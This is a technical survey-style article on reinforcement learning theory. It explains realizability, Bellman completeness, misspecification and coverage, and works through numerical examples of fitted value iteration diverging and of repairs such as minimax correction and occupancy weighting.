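# Realizability, Bellman completeness and misspecification in the theory of reinforcement learning

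## What realizability and Bellman completeness require

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner observes the state of an environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new state. It has to learn from this experience how to maximize its total reward. If there are only a few states, it can keep a separate estimate for each. Usually there are far too many (a state may be a camera image, or the text of a conversation so far), so the learner has to generalize to states it has never seen. It does this by choosing a function from a restricted set, called the function class, such as all linear functions of some chosen features or all functions that a neural network of a certain shape can compute.

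Theorems about such learners assume that the class suits the problem, and two such assumptions are common. Realizability means that the class contains the right answer. Bellman completeness means that the class also contains every intermediate answer the algorithm might try to fit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws a similar contrast. Supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct label, has no counterpart to completeness.

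### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, from the current state. Theorists assume either that an episode stops after H steps, where H is the horizon, or that the process never stops and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that rewards beyond roughly 1/(1−γ) steps add very little to a discounted total, so 1/(1−γ) serves as the horizon in the discounted setting.

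When H = 1, the process is a contextual bandit. The learner sees a state, takes one action and receives a reward, and its action does not affect what it sees next. The difficulties that completeness is meant to address arise only when H ≥ 2.

The Q-function of a policy, Q^π(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy, and a learner that knows Q* can act optimally by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value. The Bellman operator T turns any candidate function f into another function, its backup:

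(Tf)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward and E averages over the next state s′. With a finite horizon, we omit γ and write Tₕ for the operator at step h. Q* is the only function that equals its own backup. In the discounted case, applying the operator to any two functions reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous value, so repeated backups from any starting point converge to Q*. To evaluate a fixed policy π, we replace the maximum with an average over π's actions, and repeated backups then converge to Q^π.

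A learner cannot compute a backup because it knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities, only a set of observed transitions (s, a, r, s′). Fitted Q-iteration, the representative algorithm in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019), replaces each backup with a regression. Given the current candidate f, it labels every observed pair (s, a) with r + γ · max f(s′, a′), finds the member of the class with the smallest squared error on those labels, makes that the new candidate, and repeats. The deep Q-network, run on stored data with slow updates of its targets, is approximately this procedure with a neural network as the class.

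### What a guarantee looks like

The usual guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. The sample complexity is the number of observations the learner needs to achieve this. For a finite MDP with S states and A actions and no function approximation, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the optimal rate as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The factor S makes this impractical for large problems, since even a black-and-white image of 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values.

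Theorists therefore look for bounds that are polynomial in H, 1/ε and the logarithm of the size of the class, and that do not depend on S. The logarithm comes from supervised learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of one fixed predictor on n examples differs from its true error rate by at most √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). For this bound to hold for every predictor in a class F at once, one replaces δ with δ/|F|, and log(2/δ) becomes log(2|F|/δ). A class of a million predictors adds only about 14 to the logarithm. For infinite classes, other measures of capacity replace log|F|.

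The theorem of Chen and Jiang for fitted Q-iteration has this shape. If the class is Bellman complete, the algorithm comes within ε of the optimum (as a fraction of the largest possible total reward) with a number of transitions of order

C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε² (1−γ)⁴)

where C measures how well the data cover the environment. The size of the state space does not appear.

Sample-efficient reinforcement learning requires some assumption about the problem. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) recalls a "no free lunch" result for a class of policies Π: in the worst case, the learner needs on the order of the smallest of A^H, |Π| and SA observations, divided by ε², even if it can query a simulator at will. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) explains that an upper bound comes with an algorithm that solves every problem satisfying the assumptions, while a lower bound means that any algorithm given fewer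 samples fails on some problem in the family. Many individual problems may still be easy.

### Three strengths of realizability

Realizability requires a model class 𝓜, which is a set of candidate MDPs, to contain the true MDP. It requires a value class F to contain Q* and a policy class Π to contain an optimal policy.

These assumptions run from strongest to weakest, because each implies the next. Every candidate MDP has an optimal Q-function, so a realizable model class yields a realizable value class that is no larger. Every Q-function has a greedy policy, so the value class in turn yields a realizable policy class that is no larger. The converse implications fail because each conversion discards information. In a bandit with two actions, expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same optimal policy as 0.6 and 0.5, so the learner cannot tell from the policy which pair is true. Li notes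 that the weaker assumptions matter in practice because an optimal policy may have a short description even when the dynamics and optimal values are very complicated. The agnostic setting is weaker than all three, since the learner only tries to match the best policy in Π, which is not assumed to be optimal.

Realizability can also be stated for Q^π instead of Q*. To evaluate one policy, a learner needs a function class that contains that policy's Q-function, and some theorems assume the class contains the Q-function of every policy. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) uses the linear form of this all-policy assumption, under which one fixed set of features represents the Q-function of any policy. This is much stronger than assuming Q* is linear, but Che notes that in the linear setting it neither implies Bellman completeness nor follows from it.

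Realizability is a fairly easy assumption to accept. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in the field, argues that very large neural networks can probably come close to any desired function, so realizability should hold approximately. That argument does not extend to Bellman completeness.

### Why the class must contain the backups

If each observed pair (s, a) came with the label Q*(s, a) plus noise, learning Q* would be ordinary regression, and realizability would be enough. Fitted Q-iteration instead uses the labels r + γ · max f(s′, a′), where f is the current estimate and the max is over a′. The best predictor of these labels is the backup Tf, which generally differs from Q* when f does. If Tf lies outside the class, the regression returns some other function, and the error carries into the labels for later iterations. The algorithm approximates repeated backups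 only if the class contains the target of every regression.

The candidates in that sequence depend on the data, so theorists require the property for every function in the class. A class F is Bellman complete if Tf, the backup of f, is in F for every f in F. With a finite horizon and a separate class Fₕ for each step, Tₕf must be in Fₕ for every f in Fₕ₊₁. Without completeness, fitted iteration can diverge even with infinite data and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true value function.

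An obvious way out would be to drop the iteration and search directly for a function that equals its own backup, by minimizing the Bellman error f − Tf. Completeness comes back in through another door. The quantity that the data offer is the squared difference between f(s, a) and the label r + γ · max f(s′, a′), and its expected value is

‖f − Tf‖² + γ² · (average variance of max f(s′, a′) given s and a).

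The variance term depends on f, so minimizing the sum penalizes a correct candidate merely because the next state is random. In supervised regression the corresponding noise is the same for all predictors and does no harm. Two independent next states drawn from the same pair (s, a) would remove the bias, but a fixed dataset with a huge state space hardly ever contains such a pair of draws. Jiang and Xie call this the double-sampling problem and describe the standard remedy: estimate the variance term as the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the same labels, and subtract it. The estimate is right when the class contains the best predictor of those labels. That predictor is Tf, so the requirement is completeness again. (One may use a separate helper class for the subtraction, in which case that class has to contain the backups.)

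Completeness implies realizability in most settings of interest. With a finite horizon, this follows by induction. The value after the last step is 0, and the backup of 0 at step H is the final reward, which is Q* at that step, so F_H contains it. Its backup is Q* at step H − 1, and so on down to the first step. In the discounted case, Chen and Jiang give an argument for finite classes. Repeated backups of any member get strictly closer to Q* until they reach it, so they cannot repeat before then, and they must reach it because a finite class cannot contain infinitely many different functions. An infinite class can be complete without containing Q*. For example, take one state, one action, reward 0 and γ = ½, and let the class be all constants above 0 and up to 1. A backup halves the constant, so the class is complete, but it does not contain the true value, 0. Adding the limit points of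 the class restores realizability.

### A two-step example

The converse is false, as an MDP with two steps and one action shows. The reward is 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, so the true value is 1 at both. The table shows a few versions of the class, where F₁ and F₂ are the candidates at the first and second steps.

| Rewards | F₁ | F₂ | Realizable? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1 | {1} | {1} | yes | yes |
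| 0, then 1 | {1} | {0, 1} | yes | no: the backup of 0 is 0 |
| 0, then 1 | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | yes | yes |
| 1, then 0 | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | yes | no: the backup of 1 is 2 |

In the first row, the backup of the constant 1 from the second step is 0 + 1 = 1, which F₁ contains. The second row adds the constant 0 as a candidate at the second step. Its backup is 0 + 0 = 0, which F₁ does not contain, so completeness fails. Realizability still holds because the true values are still included. Adding the constant 0 to F₁ restores completeness.

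Realizability is monotone, meaning that it survives any addition to the function class, but adding functions can break Bellman completeness. In supervised learning, enlarging a class never worsens its best fit, though log|F| grows somewhat. In practice, the natural response to a poor fit is a bigger network, but Jiang and Xie point out that a richer class may violate completeness more badly than the smaller one inside it. This is one of several reasons why choosing among classes is so hard in reinforcement learning. The class of all functions is complete, but the logarithm of its size grows with the number of states, which brings back the dependence that function approximation was supposed to remove.

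The extra candidate 0 does hardly any harm in this tiny MDP, because fitted Q-iteration starts from the last step, where the reward is 1, and discards it immediately. Completeness, however, places a condition on every candidate, including those a sensible learner would never keep. Such a candidate can do harm in the Bellman-error method. For the pair of candidates with 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, the squared difference from the label at the first step is (1 − 0)² = 1. The best that F₁ = {1} can achieve on the same label is also 1, so the estimated error after the subtraction is 0, although the true squared Bellman error is 1. Here the data from the second step still expose the bad candidate, but nothing guarantees this when the horizon is long and the rewards are noisy.

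The last row of the table has the same class as the third, with the two rewards swapped. The true values are now 1 and 0, which are both in the class, but the candidate 1 at the second step has backup 1 + 1 = 2, which is not. So calling a class complete is slightly misleading, as *An Incomplete Theory for RL* observes, because completeness also depends on the MDP's rewards and transition probabilities, which enter through the Bellman operator.

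Chen and Jiang show how restrictive Bellman completeness can be. If the states are divided into groups, and the class consists of all functions that, for each action, take the same value at every state in a group, then the class is complete exactly when any two states in the same group have the same reward for every action and the same probability of moving into each group. Realizability requires only that they have the same optimal value for every action. Linear MDPs, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, are the best-known case in which the dynamics make a structured class complete.

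A learner with a realizable model class 𝓜 can construct a value class and a helper class that satisfy completeness. The value class contains the optimal Q-function of each MDP in 𝓜, and the helper class contains the Bellman backup of each of those functions under each MDP in 𝓜. The helper class has at most |𝓜|² members, so the logarithm of its size is at most twice that of 𝓜. Completeness therefore requires almost nothing beyond a realizable model class, but it is a burdensome assumption for learners that have candidate value functions and no such model class.

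Completeness also does little to identify the correct candidate. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) builds a three-step class of four functions and checks its completeness step by step. Two candidates at the last step have different best actions but the same maximum value in every state. Both therefore back up to the constant 1, which is the only candidate the middle step has to contain.

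### When the assumptions hold only approximately

Exact membership is rarely plausible, so theorists also measure misspecification, the distance from the true target to the best member of the class. Worst-case misspecification uses the largest difference over all states and actions, giving min over f of max |f − Q*|. Average misspecification uses the root mean squared difference, weighted by a distribution μ, typically the one that produced the data.

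Worst-case and average misspecification can differ greatly. If the best candidate is off by 1 in a single state that makes up a thousandth of the data, and exact elsewhere, the worst-case misspecification is 1 and the average is √0.001, or about 0.03. An assumption that the average misspecification is small is therefore easier to satisfy. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) proves an error bound in terms of the average for the evaluation of a single policy, using a contraction where other analyses assume completeness. The error of the fitted solution is at most the average misspecification divided by 1 − γ̄, where γ̄ < 1 is the factor by which the fitted update contracts distances under the chosen weighting.

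For completeness the corresponding measure is the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance from the backup of any member to its nearest neighbour in the class:

max over f in F of min over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖

The inherent Bellman error also has a worst-case and an average form, and Chen and Jiang use the square of the average form. In the two-step example, it goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 over the first three rows, while the misspecification stays at 0. A small misspecification therefore does not guarantee a small inherent Bellman error. Chen and Jiang measure the failure of realizability by the smallest squared Bellman error in the class, whereas others use the distance to the true value function. Under the worst-case norm, a function with Bellman error ε is within ε/(1−γ) of the true value function.

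### Coverage, and access to the environment

An average over the data is useful only if the data resemble what a policy will encounter. Concentrability measures how closely they do. Let d^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π visits state s and takes action a at a given step, and μ(s, a) the frequency of that pair in the data for that step. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs, steps and policies under consideration. The mean squared error under any of these policies is at most this coefficient times the mean squared error on the data. In the rare-state example, a policy that always goes to that state has a ratio of 1,000 there, and 1,000 × 0.001 recovers the full squared error of 1.

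Concentrability is a property of a dataset. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines a related property of the environment, coverability, as the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. For example, a start state might have two doors, with one policy that always goes left and one that always goes right. If 99% of the visits in the data go left, concentrability is 100, because the second policy always takes a door that only 1% of the visits use. An even mixture has a concentrability of 2, and no other mixture does better, so the coverability is 2. Coverability never exceeds the number of states times the number of actions, and it can be far smaller. If the images on a screen all derive from a handful of hidden states of a game, coverability scales with the number of hidden states and does not depend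 on the number of images.

A good function class cannot make up for data with poor coverage. Chen and Jiang show this with a tree in which each of the A^H sequences of H actions leads to its own leaf. Every leaf gives reward 1 with probability ½, except for one special leaf, where the probability is ½ + ε. The value class contains one Q-function for each possible position of the special leaf, so the logarithm of its size is only H · ln A, and with a suitable helper class both realizability and completeness hold. The learner still has to search through A^H leaves. No data distribution helps, because in this tree every distribution has concentrability exponential in H.

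The remaining ingredient is how the learner gets its observations. Li sets out the main arrangements:

- Offline data: the learner receives a fixed set of transitions drawn from μ and can collect no more.
- Online episodes: it chooses a policy, runs it from the start and watches the resulting episode, as often as its budget allows.
- Resets to states already seen (a local simulator): it can also return to any state it has met before and continue from there.
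- A full simulator (a generative model): it can ask for the reward and a random next state for any state and action, visited or not.

A full simulator can reproduce resets, and resets include ordinary online episodes as a special case, so an impossibility result for a full simulator also applies to the other two settings. Offline learning is somewhat different because its difficulty depends so heavily on μ. A sample is a single transition in some of these settings and a whole episode in others, but this changes the count by a factor of at most H, which does not affect whether a bound is polynomial.

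In online episodes the learner has to collect data with good coverage itself, and Xie and colleagues prove that it can if the class is complete. Over T episodes the total shortfall from optimal reward is at most of order H · √(C · T · log(TH|F|/δ) · log T), where C is the coverability, and the learner does not need to know which distribution attains it. Completeness and coverability together remain a standard starting point, for instance in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026). Resets weaken the requirement on the class. A learner that can return to a state and repeat an action can draw the second independent next state needed to avoid the double-sampling problem, so it can estimate Bellman errors without assuming that the class contains the backups.

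## A two-state problem where fitted value iteration diverges

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a two-state example showing that fitted value iteration can diverge on a realizable class. State 1 always moves to state 2, and state 2 always returns to itself. All rewards are 0, so both states have true value 0. The class consists of the functions with value θ at state 1 and 2θ at state 2, for all real θ, and it contains the true value function at θ = 0.

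With only one action the learner has nothing to choose and merely evaluates a fixed policy. The matching version of fitted Q-iteration is fitted Q-evaluation, which averages over the policy's next actions instead of taking the maximum. Both states lead to state 2, where the current candidate has value 2θ, so both receive the label 2γθ. If each state supplies half of the data, the regression picks the θ′ that minimizes

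(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)²

The derivative is zero when 5θ′ = 6γθ, so θ′ = 1.2γθ. For γ above 5/6 this factor exceeds 1, and the iteration diverges from every starting point except θ = 0. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 1.14:

| Iteration | θ | Candidate values at states 1 and 2 | Label for both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 and 2.28 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.30 and 2.60 | 2.47 |
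| 3 | 1.48 | 1.48 and 2.96 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 3.71 and 7.41 | 7.04 |
| 50 | 700 | 700 and 1,400 | 1,330 |

The iteration diverges because the class is not Bellman complete. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses exact backups and an exact regression. The backup of the first candidate is 1.9 at both states, but every function in the class is twice as large at state 2 as at state 1. The regression therefore gives 1.14 at state 1, which is too low, and 2.28 at state 2, where the value should have fallen from 2 to 1.9. Only the overestimate affects the next round, because both labels in that round come from state 2.

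The backup and the regression each reduce the error, but in different norms. The backup reduces the largest error over the two states from 2 to 1.9, but the regression then raises it to 2.28. The backup raises the root mean square error over the data from 1.58 to 1.90, and the regression then reduces it only to 1.80. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* traces the instability of fitted evaluation to this mismatch. Under completeness the mismatch does no harm, because the regression returns the backup unchanged.

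Bounding θ stops the divergence, but the iteration still gives the wrong answer. If the class allows only values of θ between −10 and 10, the iteration climbs from 1 to 10 and stays there. Adding the constant functions to the class corrects the answer, but only because the class then contains every function on the two states. A class that contains every function is impractical in a large problem.

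The parameters can also converge to a value function much worse than the best one in the class, as in an earlier example by Bertsekas that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy recall. They also prove that their iteration converges when the class sorts the states into groups and assigns one value to each group. The regression then averages labels within a group, and an average never exceeds the largest label, so the regression cannot increase the largest error. The error after convergence is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest spread of optimal values within a group. It is zero if the optimal values are constant within each group, even when the groups are too coarse for completeness.

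### Solving for the answer without iterating

The two-state iteration has its only fixed point at the right answer, θ = 0, unless γ is exactly 5/6. A learner could therefore solve the equation θ = 1.2γθ instead of iterating it. Least-squares temporal-difference learning for Q-functions (LSTDQ) does this for any linear class. With φ for the feature vector, it estimates

A = E[ φ(s, a) · (φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′))ᵀ ] and b = E[ φ(s, a) · r ]

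from the data, where the policy supplies the next action a′, and solves Aθ = b. Realizability and an invertible A are enough to make the true parameter the only solution. In the example A is the number (5 − 6γ)/2, which is −0.35 at γ = 0.95.

In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) show that, for large n, the resulting error in a policy's value is at most of order V/(1−γ) · √(C · log(1/δ)/n), where V is the largest possible total reward. Their coverage parameter C is (1−γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀, where φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. Suppose episodes start in state 1. At γ = 0.95, fitted iteration diverges, but C is only about 0.05. At γ = 0.83, fitted iteration converges, with its error multiplied by 0.996 at each step, but C is about 720 because A is only 0.01, so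 an error of 0.01 in b moves θ by 1.

That sensitivity matters when the class is only approximately realizable. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* cites earlier results showing that the fixed point can be arbitrarily inaccurate even when the class contains a good approximation. LSTDQ also relies on a linear class, since with a neural network there is no matrix to invert.

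### Minimizing the Bellman residual

For a general class, the learner can look for the candidate with the smallest mean squared Bellman error. At γ = 0.95, the difference between a candidate and its backup is θ − 1.9θ = −0.9θ at state 1 and 2θ − 1.9θ = 0.1θ at state 2. The mean square is 0.41θ², which is smallest at θ = 0, so the method finds the true value function here. It succeeds because each state has only one successor, so the observed label equals the backup.

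A single coin flip is enough to make it fail. A start state gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a heads state or a tails state. Heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives −1, and the episode ends. The true values are 0, 1 and −1. Let the function class be all multiples θ · (0, 1, −1), so that θ = 1 is correct. The class is also complete, since the Bellman backup of every candidate is (0, 1, −1), and fitted Q-evaluation reaches θ = 1 in one iteration.

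Now consider the squared difference between a candidate and its observed labels. At the start state the candidate's value is 0 and the label is γθ or −γθ, so the squared difference is γ²θ² however the coin lands. At heads and at tails it is (1 − θ)². With equal data from the three states, the average is

[ γ²θ² + 2(1 − θ)² ] / 3

which is smallest at θ = 2/(2 + γ²). At γ = 0.95 this is 0.69, and an infinite dataset gives the same wrong answer.

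The problem again comes from the variance of the next state's value. For any candidate f, let y = r + γf(s′) be the label. Then f − y = (f − Tf) + (Tf − y). When we square this and average, the cross term vanishes because Tf − y has mean zero given the state and action, which leaves the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of the labels. In the coin example, the variance adds γ²θ²/3. This penalizes any candidate that gives heads and tails different values, including the correct one.

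Jiang and Xie credit Baird with identifying this double-sampling problem in 1995 and with the remedy of drawing a second next state. The learner then multiplies the differences from the two draws instead of squaring one of them. In the example, the product at the start state is γ²θ² when the two flips agree and −γ²θ² when they disagree, so it averages to 0, which is the true squared Bellman error at that state.

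### The minimax correction

The remedy for a fixed dataset, subtracting an estimate of the variance term, goes back to Antos and colleagues in 2008, according to Jiang and Xie. With a helper class G, the method solves

min over f in F, max over g in G, of [ average of (f − y)² − average of (g − y)² ]

where both terms use the labels y generated by f. The variance cancels, so with unlimited data the objective for a candidate f equals

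‖f − Tf‖² − (smallest value of ‖g − Tf‖² over g in G)

The subtracted term is zero when the helper class G contains Tf. If G does not contain Tf, the method subtracts too much, and f looks more consistent than it is.

In the coin example, F is complete and can serve as its own helper class. Whatever the candidate's θ, the best helper is the function in F with parameter 1, and its average loss is γ²θ²/3. Subtracting this from the candidate's average loss leaves 2(1 − θ)²/3, which is smallest at the correct value, θ = 1.

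The two-state class is not complete. When it serves as its own helper class at γ = 0.95, the estimated squared Bellman error is 0.049θ², about an eighth of the true value, 0.41θ². The estimate is still minimized at θ = 0. At γ = 5/6 the true squared error is 0.28θ², but the estimate is 0 for every θ, so the method cannot distinguish the candidates. A helper class of constant functions fixes this because every backup in this problem is constant. Jiang and Xie note that when a linear class acts as its own helper, the minimax solution coincides with that of LSTDQ, which explains why both methods fail at the same γ.

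With a neural network the minimax problem may be hard to solve, so a statistical guarantee does not yet give a practical algorithm. The guarantee itself concerns J(π), the expected discounted reward of the policy π from the start. For a finite complete class and n independent transitions, Jiang and Xie show that with probability at least 1 − δ the error in J(π) is at most of order

V/(1−γ) · √( C · log(|F|/δ) / n )

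Here C is the concentrability coefficient for π, computed from its discounted occupancy. This is the distribution that gives the state and action visited at step t the weight (1−γ)γ^t. The proof combines a regression argument with an accounting of how errors accumulate:

1. Q^π is in the class and has no Bellman error, so its estimated error is close to zero. The candidate that the method returns has an estimated error no larger than that. A concentration argument over the whole class then bounds its true squared Bellman error on the data by order V² · log(|F|/δ)/n.
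2. Along an episode, add up the differences f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, a′), multiplying the one at step t by γ^t. All values of f cancel except the one at the start. The average of the sum is therefore the predicted value of the policy minus J(π), and it equals the mean Bellman error under the occupancy divided by 1 − γ.
3. The absolute value of that mean is at most the root mean square error under the occupancy.
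4. Replacing the occupancy by the data distribution increases the mean square by at most a factor of C, hence the root mean square by at most √C.

The horizon enters twice, because V is also proportional to 1/(1−γ) when the size of individual rewards stays fixed. So the number of transitions needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴. Increasing γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies that number by 625.

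This is still far better than what importance sampling offers without a value function, which reweights whole episodes by the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities. Jiang and Xie consider a single state with two actions, where the data come from random choices and the target policy always takes the same action. Each step can double the weight, so after 20 steps it can reach about a million, while the concentrability coefficient stays at 2.

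Step 3 can be loose, because positive and negative Bellman errors cancel in the mean but not in the mean square. Jiang and Xie therefore obtain a bound for complete linear classes that only requires the data to cover the policy's average feature vector. The parameter that Amortila and colleagues define for LSTDQ reduces to the coverage parameter in that bound when completeness holds.

### Weighting the regression by the policy's visits

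Another repair keeps fitted Q-evaluation and changes only how much each observation counts. If a share w of the data comes from state 1, the regression in the two-state problem gives

θ′ = γ · (4 − 2w)/(4 − 3w) · θ

At γ = 0.95 the factor is 1.14 for w = 0.5 and falls below 1 when w is less than about 0.18. A policy that starts in state 1 spends one step there and all later steps in state 2, so its discounted occupancy puts only 1 − γ = 0.05 on state 1. With w = 0.05 the factor is about 0.96 and the iteration converges. A learner with an even dataset gets the same effect by weighting observations from state 1 by 0.1 and those from state 2 by 1.9, although this does not make the class any closer to complete.

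The idea goes back to *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997), which proved that linear temporal-difference learning converges if states appear in the data as often as the process visits them in the long run. In the example, the process ends up in state 2 forever, so w = 0 and the factor is exactly γ. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* extends the principle to repeated regressions on offline data, with linear or nonlinear classes.

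Its contraction result uses an occupancy with its own discount factor β, which must lie between γ² and 1. If one draws a state and action from this occupancy and follows the policy for one more step, the probability of arriving at any particular pair is at most 1/β times that pair's weight in the occupancy, because the occupancy already includes the later steps of the same episodes. A backup therefore multiplies root mean square distances under the occupancy by at most γ/√β. If the class is closed and convex, regression in the same norm cannot increase these distances, so a full iteration also multiplies them by at most γ/√β. The natural choice β = γ gives a factor of √γ, or about 0.975 at γ = 0.95. A larger β speeds up the contraction but can make the weights more variable.

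The factor also determines how much misspecification can affect the fitted solution. At β = γ = 0.95, the distance from the fitted solution to Q^π is at most about 39 times the distance from Q^π to the best function in the class. This bound is large, but it shrinks to zero as the best function in the class approaches Q^π.

In practice the learner has to estimate the weights, and the finite-sample theorem adds error terms for stopping after K iterations, for a limited sample and for inaccurate weights. The weight error is always multiplied by the distance between a backup and its regression fit. Under completeness that distance is zero, so inaccurate weights add no error. With realizability alone, it is zero at Q^π and small nearby. For linear classes the weight term is proportional to the weight error times the smaller of the inherent Bellman error and the scaled misspecification. The two-state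 example is consistent with this, since any w below 0.18 leads to exactly θ = 0.

Ordinary fitted evaluation sets all weights to 1, so its weight error is the fixed difference between the data distribution and the occupancy, and more data do not reduce it. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, functions and weights, independent transitions, and a separate sample for estimating the weights. Its proof also requires a convex function class, which excludes standard neural networks of fixed width. The weights are specific to one policy, but fitted Q-iteration changes its greedy policy as it runs, so no single occupancy suits all of its regressions.

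In experiments accompanying the theorem, exact weights kept the iteration stable on a seven-state problem adapted from Baird and on randomly generated sparse MDPs, where the unweighted version converged slowly or diverged. A harder test used a pole-balancing task with estimated weights, γ = 0.98 and 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions. Weighting lowered the average error in the policy's value by 14%, from 6.000 to 5.148, and helped in 44 of the 50 datasets. Most of the error remained, so the mismatch between data and occupancy was probably not the main difficulty in that task.

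### What it takes to estimate the weights

The correct weight is the occupancy ratio, the policy's discounted occupancy divided by the data distribution. Many earlier estimators searched for a ratio that satisfies a set of balance equations, using a second class of functions to detect violations. Their guarantees typically require this second class to contain the violations of every candidate ratio, so using them would replace the completeness condition on value functions with one on the weights.

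van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, avoid the second class with an iteration that runs forward in time. The occupancy is a mixture of the start distribution, with share 1 − γ, and of the occupancy itself moved one step forward under the policy, with share γ. Each iteration weights the observed pairs by the current ratio, moves them to their observed next states, draws the policy's actions there and mixes in the start distribution. It then fits the logarithm h of the new ratio, up to normalization, by minimizing

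log(average of e^h over the data) − (1−γ) · (average of h at the start) − γ · (weighted average of h at the next pairs)

The procedure uses no rewards. In the two-state problem with a start in state 1, it needs only one update, because all the probability moves to state 2 whatever the current weights are, and the mixture puts 0.05 on state 1 and 0.95 on state 2. Even the old features suffice here, because the class of ratios proportional to e^(c·φ), with φ equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, contains the correct weights at c = ln 19.

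This iteration does not need completeness because both of its steps can be analyzed with the same measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions. The first step moves distributions forward through the transitions, which cannot increase the divergence between them, and then mixes them with the start distribution, which multiplies the divergence by at most γ. The second step picks the member of the class closest in KL divergence. If the class contains the true ratio and the logarithms of its members form a closed convex set, this step cannot move the estimate farther from the true ratio. If the class only approximates the true ratio, the remaining divergence is at most of order 1/(1−γ) times that of the best approximation.

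With n observations and a log-ratio linear in d features, van der Laan and Kallus add a statistical term of order d/((1−γ)²n), up to logarithms. Errors in policy values scale with the square root of the divergence, so they shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n. When fitted Q-evaluation uses the estimated ratio, the whole procedure's estimates converge to the truth if one class contains Q^π, another contains the occupancy ratio, and coverage is adequate. No algorithm can succeed on every problem given only realizability of Q^π and coverage, so some additional assumption must replace completeness, in this case realizability of the ratio.

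That assumption may be no easier to satisfy. The data must cover the policy's start and its next steps, and the ratio must be positive wherever there are data. The theorems also assume limits on how large the fitted log-ratios can be and how much of the data can have a ratio near zero. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that estimating the ratio can be at least as hard as estimating the value function when the policy is nearly deterministic or the state has many continuous dimensions.

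Their own experiments were designed to favour the method. In a seven-state problem modelled on Baird's, unweighted fitted evaluation multiplied errors by 2.103 per iteration, and weighting reduced this factor to 0.801. In a second problem, with continuous states and actions, the value class contained Q^π and the ratio class had the true log-ratio as one of its features. With 10,000 transitions, the root mean square error in the policy's value was about 42,000 for unweighted evaluation and 0.052 for the weighted version. A minimax method with the same value class and a separate helper class had a lower error of 0.025. The results therefore support weighting more as a way to prevent divergence than as the most accurate estimator.

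When the data do not cover the policy, van der Laan and Kallus count rewards only until the policy first reaches an uncovered state and action. If rewards are nonnegative, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value. The method also estimates the share of the occupancy it drops, which limits how far the full value can lie above that bound. For example, if the policy always leaves the covered region at step 20 and γ is 0.95, the dropped share is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

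In simulations with missing coverage and 10,000 transitions, van der Laan and Kallus's method estimated this restricted value with a median error of 0.0067, compared with 0.315 for the ordinary ratio method and 0.124 when the learner capped large ratios. Their method trains a classifier at each iteration to recognize where coverage is adequate. The class of classifiers must approximate the correct rule for every candidate ratio, a condition they compare to completeness.

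## Linear models in which completeness holds exactly or nearly

The repairs in the previous section are meant for classes that do not contain their own backups. In some environments the rewards and transitions keep every backup inside a linear class, and plain fitted iteration then works as intended. The best-known case is the linear MDP, which Jin and colleagues studied in 2020. Every state and action has a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries, and

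P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), ψ(s′)⟩ and R(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_R⟩

where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the inner product. The learner knows neither θ_R nor the vectors ψ(s′). Take any function f and write V(s′) for its largest value over the actions at s′. With a finite horizon its backup is

(Tf)(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_R⟩ + sum over s′ of ⟨φ(s, a), ψ(s′)⟩ · V(s′)
= ⟨φ(s, a), θ_R + sum over s′ of ψ(s′) · V(s′)⟩

The vector on the right of the last line does not depend on s or a, so the backup is linear in the features.

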